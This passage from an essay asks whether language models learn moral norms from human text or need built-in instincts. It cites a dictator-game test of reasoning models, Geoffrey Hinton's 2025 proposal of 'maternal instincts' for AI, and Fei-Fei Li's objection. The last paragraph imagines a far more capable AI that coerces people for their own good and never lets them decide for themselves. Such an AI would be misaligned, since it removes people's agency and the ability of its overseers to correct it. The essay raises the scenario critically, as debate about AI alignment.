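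The usual reply is that language models learn from human text, which is full of these norms. Training makes a model produce what kind people would say, whereas a psychopath only hears it, so the norms might be more central to the model's behaviour. Two of the reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested gave away about as much as people do in dictator games, although nobody had given the models an instinct to share. This may only be because they had read about dictator games, which economists often study. A test with unfamiliar options to take from the other player would be harder to pass by imitation.

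I don't think inborn drives are clearly a safer foundation for respect. They made people devoted to their own children but largely indifferent to distant strangers. Abolitionists had to extend people's concern to strangers through pamphlets, sermons and arguments, the kind of material a language model learns from. But those arguments worked on readers who could already feel pity, and nobody knows whether a model has anything that functions like pity.

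At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

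The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection points to a weakness in the comparison with a mother and baby. A crying baby can make its mother get up at night, but it can't decide where the family lives or what medicine it takes. Parents constantly coerce small children for their own good, and children put up with it partly because they grow up. But humans in the care of a much more capable AI might never reach a point where it lets them decide for themselves.
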